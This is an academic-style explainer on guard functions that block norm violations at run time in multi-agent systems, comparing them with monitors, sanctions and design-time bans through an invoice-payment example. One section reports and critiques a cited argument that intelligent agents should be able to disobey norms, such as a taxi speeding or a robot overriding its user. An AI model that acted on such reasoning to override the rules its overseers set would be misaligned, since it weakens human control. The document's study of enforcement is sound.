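# Guard functions that prevent norm violations at run time in multi-agent systems

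## What a guard function is and what it must achieve

A multi-agent system consists of several autonomous agents, usually programs, that act in a shared environment. Norms are standards of behaviour for these agents, such as prohibitions and obligations. Alechina, Dastani and Logan, writing in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), a journal issue edited by Villata, survey how designers use norms to achieve a system's overall objectives while leaving the agents some freedom of action. A norm can bind one agent (a car must have insurance) or a group (no more than eight people in a lift at once). Designers can enforce a norm by sanctions, so that an agent can break it but is penalised afterwards, or by regimentation, which makes the violation impossible, for instance by blocking forbidden messages.

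People who deploy agents built on language models can use either regimentation or sanctions. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) relied on penalties. Their simulated agents competed for customers or fish and could report one another for breaking the rules, and a report could lead to an agent's removal. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats the choice between the two as an architectural decision for any such population of agents.

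A guard function is a device for regimentation. It takes the system's history so far and returns the next states that agents may still enter, blocking the others in advance. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues introduced the idea in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (AAMAS 2015).

### States, histories and runs

In an example office, one software agent corrects invoices, a second approves them and a third pays them. Four states are enough to model the handling of a single invoice: *wait*, *edit*, *approve* and *pay*. The system starts in *wait* and can move from any state to any other, or stay where it is.

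This is a small transition system. A transition system is a triple *M* = (*S*, *R*, *V*), where *S* is a finite set of states, *R* is the set of pairs (*s*, *s′*) such that the system can step from *s* to *s′*, and *V* lists the facts that are true in each state. Some of the states are initial states. Every state must have at least one next state, so a finished process is modelled as a state that repeats forever. In the invoice model, *S* has four states, *R* contains all sixteen pairs, and the only fact true in each state is that state's name. A step stands for whatever the agents do at that moment, one at a time or in parallel. The model records the result of the step but not which agent caused it.

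A history is the finite sequence of states that the system has passed through so far, for example "wait, approve, pay". A run is an infinite sequence of states that represents one complete behaviour of the system, for example "wait, approve, pay" followed by "wait" forever. Much of the difficulty in building guards arises because norms apply to whole runs, but only a history is available at run time.

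### Norms as sets of runs

A norm divides the runs of a system into compliant and violating ones. One could in principle list the compliant runs, but there are usually infinitely many, so Alechina and colleagues write norms as formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about how facts change along a run. Besides "not", "and" and "or", it has four operators that concern the future. Each is true or false at a given position of a run:

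- **Next** *a*: *a* is true at the following position. "Tomorrow the shop is closed."
- **Eventually** *a*: *a* is true now or at some later position. "Sooner or later the parcel arrives."
- **Always** *a*: *a* is true now and at every later position. "The front door stays locked."
- *a* **until** *b*: *b* is true now or at some later position, and *a* is true at every position from now up to that one. "The oven stays on until the bread is done." The sentence is false if the bread never gets done.

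A run complies with a norm if the formula is true at the run's first position. The norm over *M* is the set of runs of *M* that start in an initial state and comply.

For the invoice, the norm is that the system enters *pay* only if it has been in *approve* before and has not been in *edit* since. The four operators are enough to express this. Let *N* stand for "(not pay until approve) or always not pay", which bans payment until the next approval, if there is one. The part after "or" is necessary because "until" is false when its second half never comes true, and an invoice that nobody approves or pays violates no norm. The whole norm is "*N*, and always (if edit then *N*)", so the ban holds from the start and every edit renews it. LTL also has operators for the past, which make the formula much shorter. Payment does not use up an approval, so "wait, approve, pay, pay" is not a violation.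 Limiting each approval to one payment requires a different norm.

Whether *pay* is a violation depends on how the system reached its current state. The survey in Villata's issue makes the same point about conditional norms with deadlines. Different paths can lead to the same state, and whether a norm has been broken depends on the path taken.

### The guard

A guard on *M* is a function *G* that assigns to every history *h* a set *G*(*h*) of states the system may enter next. The guard blocks every other step after *h* but leaves *M* unchanged, so a step blocked after one history can be allowed after another. The agents still choose among the allowed states. Alechina and colleagues place the guard in the agents' organisation, the part of the system that enables and disables the agents' options, where a component called the enforcer applies it.

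A suitable guard for the invoice always allows *wait*, *edit* and *approve*. It allows *pay* if the history contains an approval with no edit after it.

| History so far | Open next states |
|---|---|
| wait | wait, edit, approve |
| wait, approve, wait | wait, edit, approve, pay |
| wait, edit, wait | wait, edit, approve |
| wait, approve, edit, wait | wait, edit, approve |
| wait, approve, pay | wait, edit, approve, pay |

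The third agent may pay after "approve, wait", because the approval still stands, but not after "edit, wait", because the invoice has changed and nobody has approved the new version. Both histories end in the state *wait* with the same facts true, so whether the agent may pay depends only on what happened earlier.

A history is consistent with a guard if it begins in an initial state and every step in it was open when the system took it. A guard allows a run under the same two conditions. The invoice model has sixteen histories of three states, and ten of them are consistent with the guard above. The other six are "wait, wait, pay", "wait, edit, pay" and the four that begin with "wait, pay". A guard is deadlock-free if *G*(*h*) contains at least one state for every consistent history *h*.

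Two of the definitions printed in 2015 need a small correction. The definition of a guard lets it return any states of the system, so a guard could return a state that the system cannot reach in one step and count as deadlock-free while the system is stuck. The definition of consistency does not check the last step of a history. "Wait, pay" would then be consistent with the invoice guard even though the guard had closed *pay*, and a guard that opens nothing once the norm is broken would count as deadlocked after a history that cannot occur.

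### What the guard must achieve

Alechina and colleagues set three demands:

1. The runs that remain possible do not violate the norm.
2. The guard does not rule out behaviour that complies.
3. The guard is deadlock-free.

A deadlock-free guard *enforces* a norm if every run it allows is compliant. Enforcement is *perfect* if the guard allows exactly the compliant runs, which meets all three demands at once. In the theory of guards, "enforcement" means successful prevention, whereas *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* reserves the word for detection and sanctions, as opposed to regimentation.

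A guard can easily prevent all violations if nothing else is required of it. One that never opens *pay* enforces the invoice norm, but then no bill is ever paid. A less restrictive guard uses only the last state and opens *pay* after *approve* or *pay*. It also enforces the norm, since any payment then follows an approval directly or through a chain of other payments, but it forbids the compliant run "approve, wait, pay". The guard in the table avoids both faults by checking every payment against the whole history. No violating run gets through, and each step of a compliant run is open when its turn comes. The guard cannot deadlock because *wait* is always open.

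Alechina and colleagues order guards by generality. *G′* is at least as general as *G* if, after every history, *G′* opens every state that *G* opens. The guard in the table and the one that depends only on the last state are both more general than the guard that never opens *pay*. A more general guard leaves the agents more autonomy, and among deadlock-free guards it allows at least the same runs. But a guard that allows at least the same runs is not always more general, because the ordering also compares guards on histories that never occur. For example, the guard in the table allows every run that the last-state guard allows, and others too, but it is not more general. After "wait, pay", a history that neither guard allows, the last-state guard opens *pay* and the guard in the table does not.

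Enforcement is *optimal* if no other deadlock-free guard enforces the norm and allows all the same runs and more. This is equivalent to perfect enforcement when the norm has at least one compliant run and a guard may be any function of the history. Suppose a deadlock-free guard enforces the norm but excludes some compliant run. A second guard can allow everything the first allows, as well as the steps of that run. Once the system takes a step of the run that the first guard would have blocked, the second guard allows only the rest of that run. The second guard is deadlock-free, enforces the norm and allows one more run, so the first was not optimal. Optimal and perfect enforcement differ only when the choice of guards is restricted. For example, the guard described above for the invoice norm is the best of those that consider only the last state, but it is not perfect.

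Deadlock cannot trouble the invoice office, but it appears in another small model from the same paper. From the initial state *s*0 one branch leads through *s*1 and *s*2 to *s*3, where the system stays for ever. Another leads through *s*4 to *s*5, where it also stays. A fact *p* is true everywhere except in *s*3, and the norm is "always *p*". The obvious guard closes the step into *s*3 and nothing else. The system can then go from *s*0 to *s*1 to *s*2, without any violation so far, and find no open step. The right guard closes *s*1 at the very beginning, which leaves only the run through *s*4 and enforces the norm perfectly. (How far ahead a guard must look to find such traps is a separate problem.)

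The example also shows that the introduction to the 2015 paper states the deadlock requirement too loosely. It requires every compliant history to have at least one successor. If "compliant" means that the norm has not yet been violated, then "*s*0, *s*1, *s*2" is compliant, but no guard can let it continue without a violation. The formal definition requires a next state only after histories that the guard allows, and a good guard does not allow this one.

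The printed definition of enforcement also needs a repair for norms that no run of the system satisfies. One clause counts such a norm as enforced whatever the guard does, so if *p* were false in every state, "always *p*" would count as enforced even though every run violated it. Without that clause, no deadlock-free guard enforces such a norm, because the guard always allows some run and every run is a violation. Even for norms that some runs do satisfy, a perfect guard may not exist, and the standard example is an obligation without a deadline.

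### Guards and monitors

A guard is easy to confuse with a monitor, the central tool of run-time verification. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace (a history) and yields a verdict. In the version it describes for LTL, the monitor returns "false" if no continuation of the history can satisfy the formula, "true" if every continuation does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Run-time verification itself ends with the verdict and typically does not alter the program's execution.

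For the invoice norm, the verdict after "wait, edit, wait" is "inconclusive", because the office could still comply with the norm or violate it. The verdict becomes "false" only after "wait, edit, wait, pay", when the office has already paid. The guard acts one step earlier. After "wait, edit, wait", it returns a set of open states without *pay*, rather than a verdict.

A guard also needs more information than an ordinary monitor. The monitor uses only the formula and the observed trace. Leucker and Schallhart count this as an advantage, because it can then check a black box for which nobody has a model. Without a model, however, its "continuations" are all conceivable sequences of facts. In the model with the two branches, its verdict after "*s*0, *s*1, *s*2" is still "inconclusive", because the formula "always *p*" does not rule out that *p* stays true. The guard also uses the transition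 system, in which every run through *s*1 ends in *s*3.

Guards are related to an older technique in computer security called run-time enforcement. *What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?*, by Falcone and colleagues, traces this technique to Schneider's security automata, which watch a program and halt it as soon as it deviates from the desired property. Taleb and colleagues (2023) describe the aim more broadly, as supplying a proper alternative to a misbehaving execution instead of only signalling the fault. A deadlock-free guard cannot halt the agents, because it must leave them a way to continue. It can only disable steps, not insert actions of its own. Alechina and colleagues also consider guards closely related to supervisory control theory, a branch of engineering that derives controllers for discrete-event systems. They regard their own approach as more practical because it concentrates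 on constructing functions that disable steps at run time.

When a guard refuses a payment, the attempt is not added to the history, which contains only states that the system has entered. This matters in software that combines monitors with blocking. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes a monitor that reads attempts and enters a permanent violation state at the first unapproved request. If the system blocks whenever this monitor reports a violation, it will also reject every later request, including proper ones. In the invoice office, the guard refuses a payment after "edit, wait" but allows *pay* once the second agent approves the new version.

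### What the 2015 model assumes

The enforcer in the 2015 paper has a finite transition system that describes all possible behaviours of the agents. If the real office had a fifth state that the model omits, such as a refund, the guard would be undefined for histories that pass through that state, and its guarantee would no longer hold.

Alechina and colleagues also assume that the enforcer sees every past event perfectly and remembers all of it. They do this to simplify the presentation, and acknowledge in their conclusion that storing complete histories is not practical. The invoice guard only needs to remember whether an approval currently stands, but it must detect every edit. If it misses one, it will allow *pay* for a version that nobody approved.

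A guard may return any selection of next states, so this definition also implicitly assumes that the enforcer can block any step. Enforcing the invoice norm only requires the ability to block payments, but in the model with the two branches the enforcer must be able to block the harmless-looking step into *s*1.

Ferrando sets out what blocking requires in a system of language-model agents that call external tools. Every effect must pass through a checkpoint that holds the operation back while the check runs. The check must reject every unsafe candidate, and the operation must not go ahead if the check rejects it or itself fails. The checkpoint must also handle decisions and effects in strict order, so that each check reflects what has actually happened up to that moment. Otherwise, for example, an invoice can be edited between the check and the payment, and the system pays the changed invoice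 based on an outdated history.

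## Deciding whether to prevent violations or to punish them

A checkpoint of this kind takes effort to build, and once it works, agents cannot violate a norm even if it turns out to be mistaken. For many norms, a penalty is enough. The builder therefore has to decide for each norm whether to prevent violations or punish them.

### What blocking and punishing require

A guard can block an action only if it controls whether that action happens. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) places the limit of this control at the edge of the computer system. A bank's software can ensure that an account is never overdrawn, because the balance is a record inside the system, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the balance. A library cannot make borrowers return their books within two weeks, so it has to rely on fines.

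Punishing a violation requires someone to notice it, trace it to an agent and impose a penalty that affects agents' behavior. Noticing is often the hard part. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, reporting was voluntary and rare, so many violations may have gone unreported. The researchers suggest requiring each agent to periodically review the actions of another agent chosen at random. These reviews also use resources. In *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems*, Criado objects that proposals often assume monitoring uses none, and offers a monitor that selects which resources to deploy.

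Software agents also need a substitute for fines and prison. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists several: a lower reward signal for agents that learn from rewards, the loss of tools, shared memory or communication channels, and exclusion from the network. The penalty has to outweigh the gain from the violation, and it must be larger when detection is rarer. If the payment agent gains 10 by skipping an approval and auditors catch one such payment in five, the penalty must exceed 50 for skipping approvals to be a loss on average.

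Blocking violations works on every agent, whatever its goals, provided the model is correct and nothing bypasses the guard, whereas a penalty only gives agents a reason to comply. But blocking also reduces agents' autonomy. As Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018) point out in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, a fined agent keeps its options and loses only some of its resources. A perfect guard removes only the runs that violate norms, so the dispute is about whether the freedom to violate them has any value.

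### Both methods as changes to a game

Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe both methods as changes to a game tree. In their simplest example, an agent chooses between a compliant move with a payoff of 0 and a violating move with a payoff of 1. Regimentation deletes the violating branch. Sanctioning keeps both branches but changes the payoffs, for instance by swapping the 0 and the 1, so that violating is no longer rational.

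Grossi and his co-authors use "perfect enforcement" to mean that the change in payoffs is infallible, which differs from the perfect enforcement of guards. Their formal condition is that some compliant outcome gives the agent a higher payoff than every violating outcome. This is sufficient if the agent is alone, but it can fail with two agents. Suppose that agent A can violate the norm for a payoff of 1, or comply and let agent B choose whether A gets 2 or 0. The condition holds, since 2 is more than 1, but if B prefers to give A nothing, A does better by violating. The designer has to compare the outcomes that A can expect given what B will do, and Grossi and his co-authors note that games with more players require equilibrium concepts.

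Usually someone also has to carry out the punishment. Grossi and colleagues add an enforcer, who moves after the agent and can punish or reward it. The enforcer has a duty to punish after a violation and to reward otherwise. If it receives 1 for doing its duty and 0 for neglecting it, the only equilibrium is for both to comply. But someone must control the enforcer's payoffs, and that person may need an enforcer as well. This regress stops only at a level where compliance is automatic or violations are impossible.

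The problem is also practical. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let language-model agents punish free-riders in a public goods game, where each punishment reduced the punisher's own payoff. Under such rules, a rational agent may prefer to leave punishment to others. One remedy in Grossi and colleagues is to regiment the enforcer, so that agents remain free to break the norm but a guard prevents the enforcer from leaving a violation unpunished.

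### The case for blocking

Some harm is irreversible. If the office pays a forged invoice and the recipient disappears, penalizing the payment agent does not bring the money back.

Some agents do not respond to penalties. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that many agents write together, assumes that agents may retain nothing between sessions and lose little when their reputation suffers. It therefore uses sanctions partly to contain offenders, by limiting how often they can act or suspending their privileges. These sanctions also block actions, but only after a first offence.

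In large groups, penalties may also come too late or reach the wrong agent. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that when many agents contribute to a bad outcome, responsibility spreads so thinly that no single agent's contribution is decisive. Agents also do much of the monitoring, often inside the same pipeline as the agents they monitor. The paper predicts that norms will erode where interaction is densest and least observed, and recommends placing mandatory constraints at interfaces and resource boundaries. This prediction comes from a theory of how training shapes agents, so it carries less weight than a measurement would.

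Raising the penalty does not always help. Grossi and colleagues mention the common assumption that very high punishments leave an agent with no incentive to comply once it has broken a norm. For example, an agent that already faces permanent removal loses nothing more by committing a second violation.

### The case against blocking

Designers sometimes choose the wrong norm, and violations can reveal the mistake. Dell'Anna and his co-authors imagine a ten-kilometre road with a speed limit of 15 km/h, in a system whose objective is that no car spends more than 35 minutes on the road. A car that obeys the limit takes 40 minutes. If the limit carries a fine, some cars will break it, and the records will show that the objective is met when they do. The designer can then raise the limit to 20 km/h, at which the trip takes 30 minutes. If a guard held every car to 15 km/h, the records would contain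 only late cars. Here arithmetic exposes the error in advance, but in more complex systems violations may be the only evidence of what would happen under another norm. A guard can log refused attempts, which show that agents tried to do something else, but not what would have happened if they had succeeded.

Blocking violations also leaves fallback duties unused. Suppose a second rule requires the office to recall any unapproved payment as its next step. While the guard works, this rule never applies and nobody practises the recall. If the guard fails, for instance because it missed an edit, the office depends on a procedure it has never used. Under the invoice norm, an unapproved payment is a violation whether or not it is recalled, so the builder has to state the recall duty as a separate norm. The builder can then punish the unapproved payment and regiment the recall, by closing every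 next state except the one in which the recall takes place.

### Disobedience

In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) raise the broadest objection to regimentation, that an intelligent agent should be able to disobey. In their view, designers can write constraints that cover every situation only for small, controlled environments. They also warn that turning norms into constraints is tempting in digital environments because people are easier to restrict there than in the physical world. This can infringe people's rights and make society less safe.

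The proposed procedure detects a violation, classifies it and then responds. It distinguishes unintentional violations from four kinds of disobedience. The last column of the table adds what a guard would change in each case.

| Kind | Example | Proposed response | Effect of blocking instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds to save time | Penalty and an audit | Prevents the violation; a log of attempts can still inform the audit |
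| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger needs urgent medical care | Record of the violation, no penalty | Delays treatment |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post images that a platform bans, to change the rule | Penalty and a record for those who review the rule | Stops the protest |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show off his wealth | Penalty, with no say in reform | Prevents the violation and denies the owner the show |

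The classification depends on the agent's reasons and on whether it acts openly. An agent that claims an exception must support the claim with evidence. A case that fits no other category counts as direct disobedience. A violation stays on the record even if its penalty is waived, so reviewers can still see how often agents needed the exception.

The argument is strong against guards that would block exceptions or protest, particularly where the guard restricts people. It has little force for trolling and mistakes. Trolls want the penalty, which is a reason to block their violations instead of punishing them. A payment agent that overlooks an edit has no reason for disobeying that others need to consider. Slavkovik and colleagues themselves accept constraints for programs without agency, and the invoice office is a very small, controlled environment.

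In another of their examples, a robot guide dog disobeys its user's order to go forward at a green light when a car is running the red. A guard for the norm "follow the user's commands" would leave the dog no option but to step into the road, whereas a guard for "never walk in front of a moving car" would block that step. The example therefore shows the danger of regimenting the wrong norm, but it doesn't rule out regimenting a better one.

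The proposed procedure has not been implemented. It assumes an infallible institution and has no process for contesting the institution's decisions. Judging after the event does give the institution more time. It can examine the taxi's reasons once the passenger is in hospital, whereas a guard has to decide while the passenger waits.

### Writing exceptions into the norm

A defender of guards can reply that the taxi needs a better norm, one that forbids speeding unless a passenger is in a medical emergency. The same repair works for the office. The builder adds a fact *urgent* and splits each state into two versions, one where the fact is true and one where it is false. The builder then replaces "not pay" with "not pay or urgent" throughout the invoice norm. A guard for the new norm allows an urgent payment even without an approval.

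This works only for exceptions that someone foresaw, and Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that designers often cannot anticipate every state a system may reach. A guard's decision depends only on the history, so if the model contains no fact that distinguishes an emergency from an ordinary day, both produce the same history and the guard must treat them alike.

The exception also gives agents an incentive to claim it. If the payment agent can mark its own payments as urgent, it can get any payment past the guard, so another agent or a person has to confirm the claim. The builder can also let a person authorise any blocked step. This covers unforeseen cases too, provided the person answers in time and understands the request.

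### Between blocking and punishing

Grossi and colleagues describe a way to block fewer actions, which they call retarded (that is, delayed) preconditions. The system lets an action go ahead, checks the result, and undoes the action if the result is unacceptable. Their example is a rule against throwing a six with a die. An enforcer who can only permit or forbid throws must forbid them all, but one who can undo a throw needs to intervene only when a six appears. Databases already reverse conflicting updates in this way. The method does not work for irreversible harm, which is the kind most important to prevent.

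The predictions a guard uses to prevent violations can also be used to punish them. At the end of their 2015 paper, Alechina and colleagues suggest allowing the violating steps and attaching sanctions to the states they lead to. They call the interplay of prediction and sanctions interesting but challenging, and do not develop the idea further.

In the earlier model with two branches, the violation occurs in *s*3, but the only choice comes at the start, between *s*1 and *s*4. A sanction imposed in *s*3 punishes a step that had no alternative, possibly taken by an agent who had no part in the earlier choice. A guard predicts the violation and closes *s*1, so a sanction based on the guard could fall on the step that made the violation inevitable. The enforcer would still have to find out who took that step.

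A guard used in this way must also return sensible results after a violation, which a blocking guard never has to do. After "wait, pay", every continuation breaks the invoice norm. A guard that opens only states from which the whole run can still comply would then open none, and the agents would be fined even for waiting. The guard in the invoice table avoids this by closing only *pay* at that point, so the agents are not fined again until the next unapproved payment.

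Alechina and colleagues also suggest that agents could compute which of their options cause violations and then decide whether to obey. This preserves autonomy but does not guarantee compliance, because an agent can ignore the result.

*Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) develops such a filter for agents that have already decided to obey. Its example is a search-and-rescue robot that joins teams with different rules. In one team, a robot must tell the others that it has surveyed a room before it moves to another. Nobody can program every such rule in advance, so the robot receives the norms at run time, as formulas of temporal logic, and a separate layer applies them to its decisions. The layer blocks forbidden actions. Unlike a guard, it can also trigger required ones, such as sending the message, even if the robot's own program would not have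 chosen them.

The layer handles norms about the current and the next step, and van Riemsdijk and her co-authors prove that every behaviour it generates complies with these norms. But a stopped agent counts as compliant in the proof, and an agent stops if every available action would break a norm. In the model with two branches, an agent whose only norm forbids the action that leads to *s*3 could move through *s*1 to *s*2 and get stuck there. A guard with a model of the whole system prevents this.

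Timing causes similar problems. An agent that postpones required actions until the last moment may find two of them due at once, while one that performs them immediately may end up in a state where the norms forbid its next planned action. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues leave the choice of which norm to break in such cases to future work. However, their method needs no model of the other agents, and it can prevent actions that no outside enforcer controls. For example, a customer's own software can avoid writing a bad cheque, which the bank cannot block.

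### When to block

Where the enforcer controls the step at all, these conditions favour blocking it:

- The harm is irreversible, or too large for any penalty to make good.
- Violations are hard to detect or to trace to an agent, or the agents do not respond to penalties.
- The model contains the facts on which legitimate exceptions depend, and someone other than the acting agent confirms them.
- The guard restricts software in a narrow task, and does not take away people's means of protest.
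- Someone reviews the refused attempts and has the authority to change the norm.

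## Choosing between a design-time check and a run-time guard

A builder can sometimes prevent violations without a guard by working on a model of the system before it starts. Verification checks whether every run of a fixed system complies, without changing the system. Removal deletes forbidden steps from the model, and the builder then constructs the system to match. Alechina and colleagues hold that a guard is in general more flexible and less restrictive than methods that alter the model at design time. This is true when a guard is compared with the simplest kind of removal, but not when it is compared with removal that takes the history into account.

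### Verifying a fixed system

Computer scientists call this kind of verification model checking. A model checker is a program that takes a transition system and a formula and determines whether every run of the system satisfies the formula. If some run does not, the model checker can return it as a counterexample.

The invoice model fails the check because it contains all sixteen steps, so a run can begin with "wait, pay". But that model describes everything the three agents could do. Suppose the builder has the payment agent's source code and sees that it pays only in the step directly after an approval. In a model of this particular office, the only step into *pay* comes from *approve*, and the model checker confirms that the norm holds. The office needs no guard as long as it keeps using that program. Builders can check a protocol the same way, by modelling every exchange of messages it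 permits.

Verification can also check norms that are hard for guards to enforce. If the payment agent always pays in the step after an approval, a model checker can confirm that a payment eventually follows every approval. No guard can enforce this obligation perfectly in the original model, because it has no deadline, so no single postponement violates it.

According to the survey in Villata's issue, the time needed for LTL model checking grows linearly with the size of the system and exponentially with the length of the formula. Norms are often short, so the size of the system tends to be the larger problem. Each additional invoice that the office handles in parallel quadruples the number of states.

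A positive result from a design-time check applies only to the system that the builder modelled. If someone installs a new version of the payment agent, the builder has to repeat the check. Without a run-time guard, a program fault that the model leaves out can still cause the office to make an unapproved payment.

### Removing transitions from the model

When verification fails, the builder can restrict the system until it passes. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, studied how designers can choose such restrictions ahead of time and suggested mobile robots as an application.

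Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (2010), use a transition system in which each step is labelled with the agent that takes it. They define a *normative system* as a set η of forbidden steps such that every state still has a next state after the designer deletes η from *R*, the set of all steps. The designer's objective is a temporal-logic formula, and η is *effective* if the remaining system satisfies it. The objective corresponds to the norm in the theory of guards, and η corresponds to the guard.

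The condition that every state must keep a next state rules out the trap in the model with two branches. Deleting only the step from *s*2 to *s*3 would leave *s*2 without a next state, so this deletion does not count as a normative system. Deleting the step from *s*0 to *s*1 does count, and it leaves the same single run as the perfect guard.

A guard has no advantage here because the safety of a step depends only on where it leads. A guard also has no advantage whenever each violation is a single forbidden state or step, as in "never go directly from *edit* to *pay*". The designer can delete every step that violates the norm or leads to a doomed state, meaning a state from which every continuation violates the norm. If no initial state is doomed, exactly the compliant runs remain.

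### Which agents have to comply

Agents may still be able to take a step in the real system after it is deleted from the model. If the restriction exists only as a rule in the agents' programs, some agents may lack the rule or ignore it. Ågotnes and his co-authors therefore ask whose compliance matters. They call a group of agents *sufficient* if the objective holds whenever all its members comply, regardless of which other agents comply, and *necessary* if the objective holds only when all its members comply.

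In one example, four agents at a conference share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent *a* needs the printer and a PC, *b* the printer and a scanner, *c* a scanner and a PC, and *d* only a scanner. They act in turn, and each takes what it needs when it can. The rule requires an agent that holds everything it needs to release it all at its next turn. The objective is for each agent to hold everything it needs at once, again and again.

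Both *a* and *b* are necessary, because either could keep the only printer forever. Together they are not sufficient, because *c* and *d* could keep both scanners and *b* would never get one. Adding *c* or *d* makes the group sufficient. If *a* leaves the conference, any two of the other three are sufficient, so the rule tolerates any one defector.

Ågotnes and colleagues show that sufficiency is easy to check for objectives that concern all runs. Additional compliance only removes runs, so it cannot make such an objective false. The designer therefore needs to test only the case in which nobody outside the group complies. If an objective requires that some run of a certain kind exists, additional compliance may remove that run. Deciding sufficiency is then co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

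In the invoice office, the payment agent takes every step into *pay*, so its compliance is both necessary and sufficient. The builder can verify only the payment agent's program, or guard only that agent, and leave the other two unrestricted.

### Why fixed bans are too coarse for the invoice

The history "wait, approve, wait, pay" complies with the invoice norm, but "wait, edit, wait, pay" violates it. Both end with the step from *wait* to *pay*, so a designer who deletes that step to prevent the violation also bans the compliant history. A guard can allow the step in the first case and block it in the second because its decision can depend on the history.

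The designer has to delete the step from *wait* to *pay*, because the office starts in *wait* and could otherwise pay immediately. This also rules out every compliant run in which the office waits between an approval and the payment. The designer can delete the step from *edit* to *pay* without losing any compliant runs, since paying directly after an edit is always a violation. With these two deletions, the office behaves exactly as it would under the guard that considers only the last state.

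Researchers who study design-time methods have also tried to restrict agents as little as possible. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, look for laws that let agents achieve their goals with the fewest constraints, so that agents can change their behaviour when their abilities or objectives change. The two deletions in the invoice office are minimal in the sense that restoring either step would allow a violation. They still block the sequence "wait, approve, wait, pay", as does every other set of fixed bans that enforces the norm.

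### Bans that change with the history

In the invoice office, fixed bans prevent violations but also block some compliant runs. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in which fixed bans cannot achieve the objective.

One producer supplies two consumers and can make one item at a time. The system alternates between two rounds. In the first, every consumer without an open order places one. In the second, the producer fills one of the open orders. Both consumers are therefore waiting whenever the producer has to choose, and the system is in the same state each time. The objective is for the producer to eventually fill every order in every run.

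The designer has three options in that state:

- **Forbid serving the first consumer.** The first consumer never receives anything.
- **Forbid serving the second consumer.** The second consumer never receives anything.
- **Forbid nothing.** The producer may serve the same consumer every time, and the other waits for ever.

Forbidding both deliveries is not an option, because the producer would have no action left. Huang and his co-authors also consider a weaker objective, that it always remains possible for each order to be filled eventually. The system meets this objective without bans but fails it under either ban.

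A norm that makes the producer alternate between the consumers solves the problem. The ban then depends on whose turn it is, and the state of the system does not contain this information. The solution is a *dynamic normative system*, which adds a memory to the bans. It has four parts:

- *Q*, a set of normative states, which are the possible contents of the memory
- δₙ, a function that lists the forbidden joint actions for each pair of a system state and a normative state, and always leaves at least one available joint action
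- δᵤ, a function that updates the normative state when the system enters a new state
- *q*₀, the initial normative state

A joint action is the combination of what all agents do in one step. In the example, *Q* contains the numbers 1 and 2. While the number is 1, the norm forbids every joint action in which the producer does not serve the first consumer. After the delivery, the number changes to 2. A set of fixed bans is the special case in which *Q* has only one element.

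The general version of this rule needs a correction. As printed, it makes each producer serve every consumer in turn, including those who never order from it. In a larger example that Huang and colleagues give, with two producers and three consumers, the first delivery leaves the first producer having to serve the second consumer, who wants only the other producer's goods. No permitted delivery matches an open order, so the system is stuck. To fix this, it is enough to lift the ban whenever the consumer whose turn it is has no open order with that producer. The producer still fills every order, because an order stays open until that consumer's turn comes.

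Whether fixed bans fail depends on how the consumers behave. If the designer could also make a consumer that has just received its item skip a round while the other is waiting, the open orders would show whose turn it is, and fixed bans would suffice. Memory is necessary only when the state of the system does not contain the relevant history.

Memory also makes the design problem harder. Deciding whether there is a set of fixed bans that achieves an objective is NP-complete, a result that Huang and colleagues credit to Shoham and Tennenholtz. A proposed set is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds a working set quickly in every case. With memory, the problem becomes EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. The number of normative states required may also be exponential in the size of the problem.

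### Where the extra freedom comes from

Alechina and colleagues claim that guards can do more than the fixed bans of Ågotnes and his co-authors, who delete steps from the model permanently, because a guard disables steps depending on the history. The claim is correct for fixed bans on the original model. Every set of these bans corresponds to a guard that considers only the last state, so guards can do everything fixed bans can. The invoice norm shows that they can do more.

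But a designer can add memory to the model before deleting anything. For the invoice norm, the memory only needs to record whether an approval currently stands. The product of the model and this memory has six states that the original office can reach.

| State | Does an approval stand? | Step to *pay* |
|---|---|---|
| wait | no | delete |
| wait | yes | keep |
| edit | no | delete |
| approve | yes | keep |
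| pay | yes | keep |
| pay | no | out of reach after the deletions |

The state *wait* now appears twice, so the designer can delete the step to *pay* from one version and keep it in the other. This rules out the history "wait, edit, wait, pay" but still allows "wait, approve, wait, pay". The remaining runs are exactly those that the perfect guard allows.

This works for every guard with a finite memory. The output of such a guard depends on the last state *s* and the content *q* of its memory, which it updates after each step. The states of the product are the pairs (*s*, *q*). If the guard closes the state *s′* at (*s*, *q*), the designer deletes the corresponding step from the product. The history determines the content of the memory, so each run of the original system matches exactly one run of the product. That matching run remains after the deletions if and only if the guard allows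 the original run.

The translation also works in the other direction. Given a product with some steps deleted, a guard can compute *q* from the history and open the states that a remaining step leads to. A dynamic normative system is therefore almost the same as a guard with finite memory. They differ when one joint action can lead to several states, because the dynamic normative system has to forbid or permit all of them together, whereas the definition of a guard allows it to close just one.

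A guard may be any function of the history, so it could need unlimited memory. Unlimited memory does not help to enforce LTL norms perfectly, because an LTL formula distinguishes only finitely many kinds of history. But the norm that the office never makes more payments than it has given approvals lies outside LTL. A perfect guard for this norm has to keep a count that can grow without limit, so no finite product can replace it.

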